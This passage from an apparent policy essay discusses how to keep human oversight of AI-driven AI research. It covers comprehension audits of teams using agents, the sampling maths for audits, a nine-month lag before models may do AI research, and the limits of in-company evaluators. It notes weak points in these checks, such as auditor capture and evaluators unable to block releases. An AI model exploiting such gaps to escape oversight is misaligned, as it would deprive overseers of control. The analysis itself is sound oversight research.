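The audited work might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a company trains its models. An audit can cover hundreds of agent runs, because the people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it. The auditors study the code and records, then question the team in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. They give short notice so that the team doesn't have time to learn what it should already know. Team members can use AI to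 find and display files, but not to answer questions.

For every important aspect of the work, at least one person on the team has to be able to answer questions adequately. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and why the team made the decisions it did. It also needs to be familiar with the main findings and how it reached them. Nobody has to explain an AI model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

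The auditors then give one of three grades:

| Grade | When the auditors give it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team shows acceptable understanding of everything examined | Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The team fails on a less important part, or has lost a member who understood it | A manager has to fix the problem by a deadline |
| Failure | The team has one critical gap or a general pattern of poor understanding | The company pauses the work and the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap |

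After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal. A team that does not hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions until it has held it.

The audit tests whether people understand their work, so a team can pass with work that is wrong. In one of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional examples, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure but passes because its members know what they left undone. Mistakes of scientific judgement lead only to recommendations. An audit could therefore expose a safety team that accepted an agent's conclusion without knowing how the agent reached it, but it wouldn't catch a flawed safety argument that the whole team understood and believed.

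### What 17 audits can find

Comprehension audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, so auditors need to examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of all contributions would fail and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 44 audits if 10% would fail, and 90 if 5% would. These numbers barely depend on how much work the company produces, so agents can produce ten times as much without adding to the auditors' workload.

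If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. A clean result is weaker evidence that failures are rare, because if 16% would fail, the same number of audits would still find nothing about one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, they need 35 audits for the same 99% chance. For rarer problems, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to rely on warning signs as well, such as a drop in the time people spend inspecting what their agents produce.

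They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months. It would use about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. Each audit would take about 45 hours of expert time, which is a lot for the few people qualified to do it but very little for a leading AI company.

Most of the work would fall on the teams, which would have to spend enough time on their agents' output to understand it. If agents produced ten times as much, the teams would have to spend more time studying it or accept less of it. This requirement would help safety research keep pace with capabilities research, because the audits cover both. In the simple model of research speed, capabilities researchers are assumed to spend 2% of their old working time understanding results. If they had to spend 20%, and AI made all other work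 ten times faster, both fields would move at 3.6 times their old pace. A company in a race would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower standard.

### Objections and a missing test

No laboratory has piloted comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They also respond to several objections.

Teams might cheat by studying just before the meeting. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and a ban on punishing individuals gives people less reason to try. The ban is also meant to address the worry that companies will scapegoat staff who couldn't realistically control the agents. The ban may be hard to maintain, because colleagues will know whose audit stopped a release.

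Auditors who need a company's money or cooperation may avoid failing its teams. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law under which companies can't choose their own auditors. However, the market for auditors is still small, and they mostly depend on companies for access.

Another objection is that people no longer need to understand the work if AI systems can review it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should keep people in control until someone has made a strong safety case for doing without them. This puts the burden of proof on those who favour a handover, which seems right for work that shapes the next generation of models but less obviously right for a routine change to a website.

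Bodkin and colleagues are less convincing on competitive pressure. They argue that company leaders have their own reasons to avoid losing understanding, but such a loss may take years to show, while a delayed release costs money immediately. The software company that He and colleagues describe, for example, cut back on human review and saw no rise in reverted changes. Bodkin and colleagues accept that rules binding every competitor would be the strongest protection.

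A pilot would show whether two auditors who grade the same meeting separately agree at least 90% of the time. It couldn't show whether a high pass rate meant that staff understood their work or that the audits were too easy. As a control, the organisers could include volunteers who had only skimmed the project they were answering questions about. If the auditors passed them too, the test would be too weak.

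### A lag before AI can build AI

Another way to help people keep up is to slow the work they have to check. One proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The paper appeared in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing AI development.

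The delay would give people time to study a model before it helped build its successor. METR took nine weeks to review part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. A review of that length would leave about seven months to act on the findings. Outsiders would probably get to use each model before the company could use it for research, which would also help expose faults. The rule would have its largest effect when models were improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

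The simple model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose the newest model makes everything except checking a hundred times faster, while a nine-month-old one makes it ten times faster. For every ten years' worth of capabilities progress, the lag would raise safety progress from 1.4 years' worth to 4.2. If only safety researchers could use the newest model, the figure would rise to 5.7. Most of the benefit comes from slowing capabilities research, and safety research would still progress more slowly than capabilities research.

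An exemption for safety research would also be hard to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting companies' safety research to a fixed share of their computing power and making them publish nearly everything it produces. A company that used this share for capabilities research would therefore help its competitors. But safety researchers might then avoid testing the company's latest methods, because publication could reveal them. Outside auditors would still need to see how staff used AI to tell which activities counted as AI research.

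The main competitive worry is China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress builds on American models and methods. It concludes that the United States could slow down for a limited time without losing its lead, and speed up again if necessary. If these estimates are wrong, the country could fall behind before anyone noticed. A federal rule would at least remove companies' fear of losing to another American company that ignored it.

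The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% monthly chance of existential catastrophe for each company, as judged by outside assessors. That would reward a company for making its models safer, not just for going slower. But it would also require frequent overall safety assessments, which are the judgements experts find hardest to make.

### Evaluators inside the companies

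According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed capability checkpoints in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, under which a company would have to pause or add safeguards when its models reached a specified level of ability. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and called for governments to require this of developers. OpenAI made a similar commitment later that month. Neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their own research.

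METR had already begun work of this kind at Anthropic for its October assessment of research speed. The work took the equivalent of about 1,100 working hours, slightly more than the auditors' time in Bodkin and colleagues' proposed pilot. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found security weaknesses, but training had resumed before they reported them.

An evaluator inside a company may be able to inform people but not stop anything. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The rule's force would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to keep up with new models.

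In June, Amodei called for a much stronger rule, which would require outside testing in four areas, including automated research, and give a government agency the power to block or withdraw dangerous models (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Under such a rule, a shortage of evaluators could delay a release instead of letting an unchecked model through. Developers would then have a commercial reason to want more evaluators, but also to press them for quick approval. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise argues that democratic governments, rather than any single laboratory, should decide the pace of AI progress.

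### Senior judgement and institutions

The supply of people able to do this work also depends on what funders pay for. David Africa, who graded one of the agents' papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, had argued in March that funders should stop paying mainly for people to carry out clearly specified technical work in alignment and should fund senior researchers with good judgement instead. His reason, given in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), was that he expected AI to take over nearly all such work within six to twelve months.

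Africa believed the harder part is turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, someone has to define deception well enough to write a test for it, and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Three of the five research agendas he considered did not yet have such questions. He expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no dramatic change within 18 months. He thought choosing which directions to pursue would be the last thing to be automated.

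The study Africa later took part in supports his view in two projects, where the agents did nearly all the engineering but chose poor experiments. He admits there is little quantitative evidence about how well AI can formulate research questions. He also notes that better ways to check alignment claims could suddenly make this work much easier to automate, and he is unsure of his advice to hire heavily.

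Paying for good judgement should also help with checking, because someone who can frame a question well can usually tell better whether an answer addresses it. But more money can't quickly create senior researchers. In the short run, it mostly moves them between employers or brings them in from neighbouring fields such as mathematics and cognitive science. If funders stopped paying for implementation altogether, junior researchers could also lose the work through which they gain judgement. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that funders could compromise by paying some junior researchers to do work that AI could do faster, so that they learn to supervise AI.

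*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at this year's International Conference on Machine Learning, emphasizes institutional capacity instead. Even an excellent researcher can do little if nobody has to act on their objections. Both arguments can be right, since an audit board needs members with good judgment and the authority to stop a release.

Institutions take time to build, which is a serious problem if most alignment work happens in a critical period of six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends choosing auditors and negotiating their access now, before any rule requires it. It also suggests a trial in which companies reserve 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety research. A company that ran the trial alone would give up that computing power while its competitors kept theirs.
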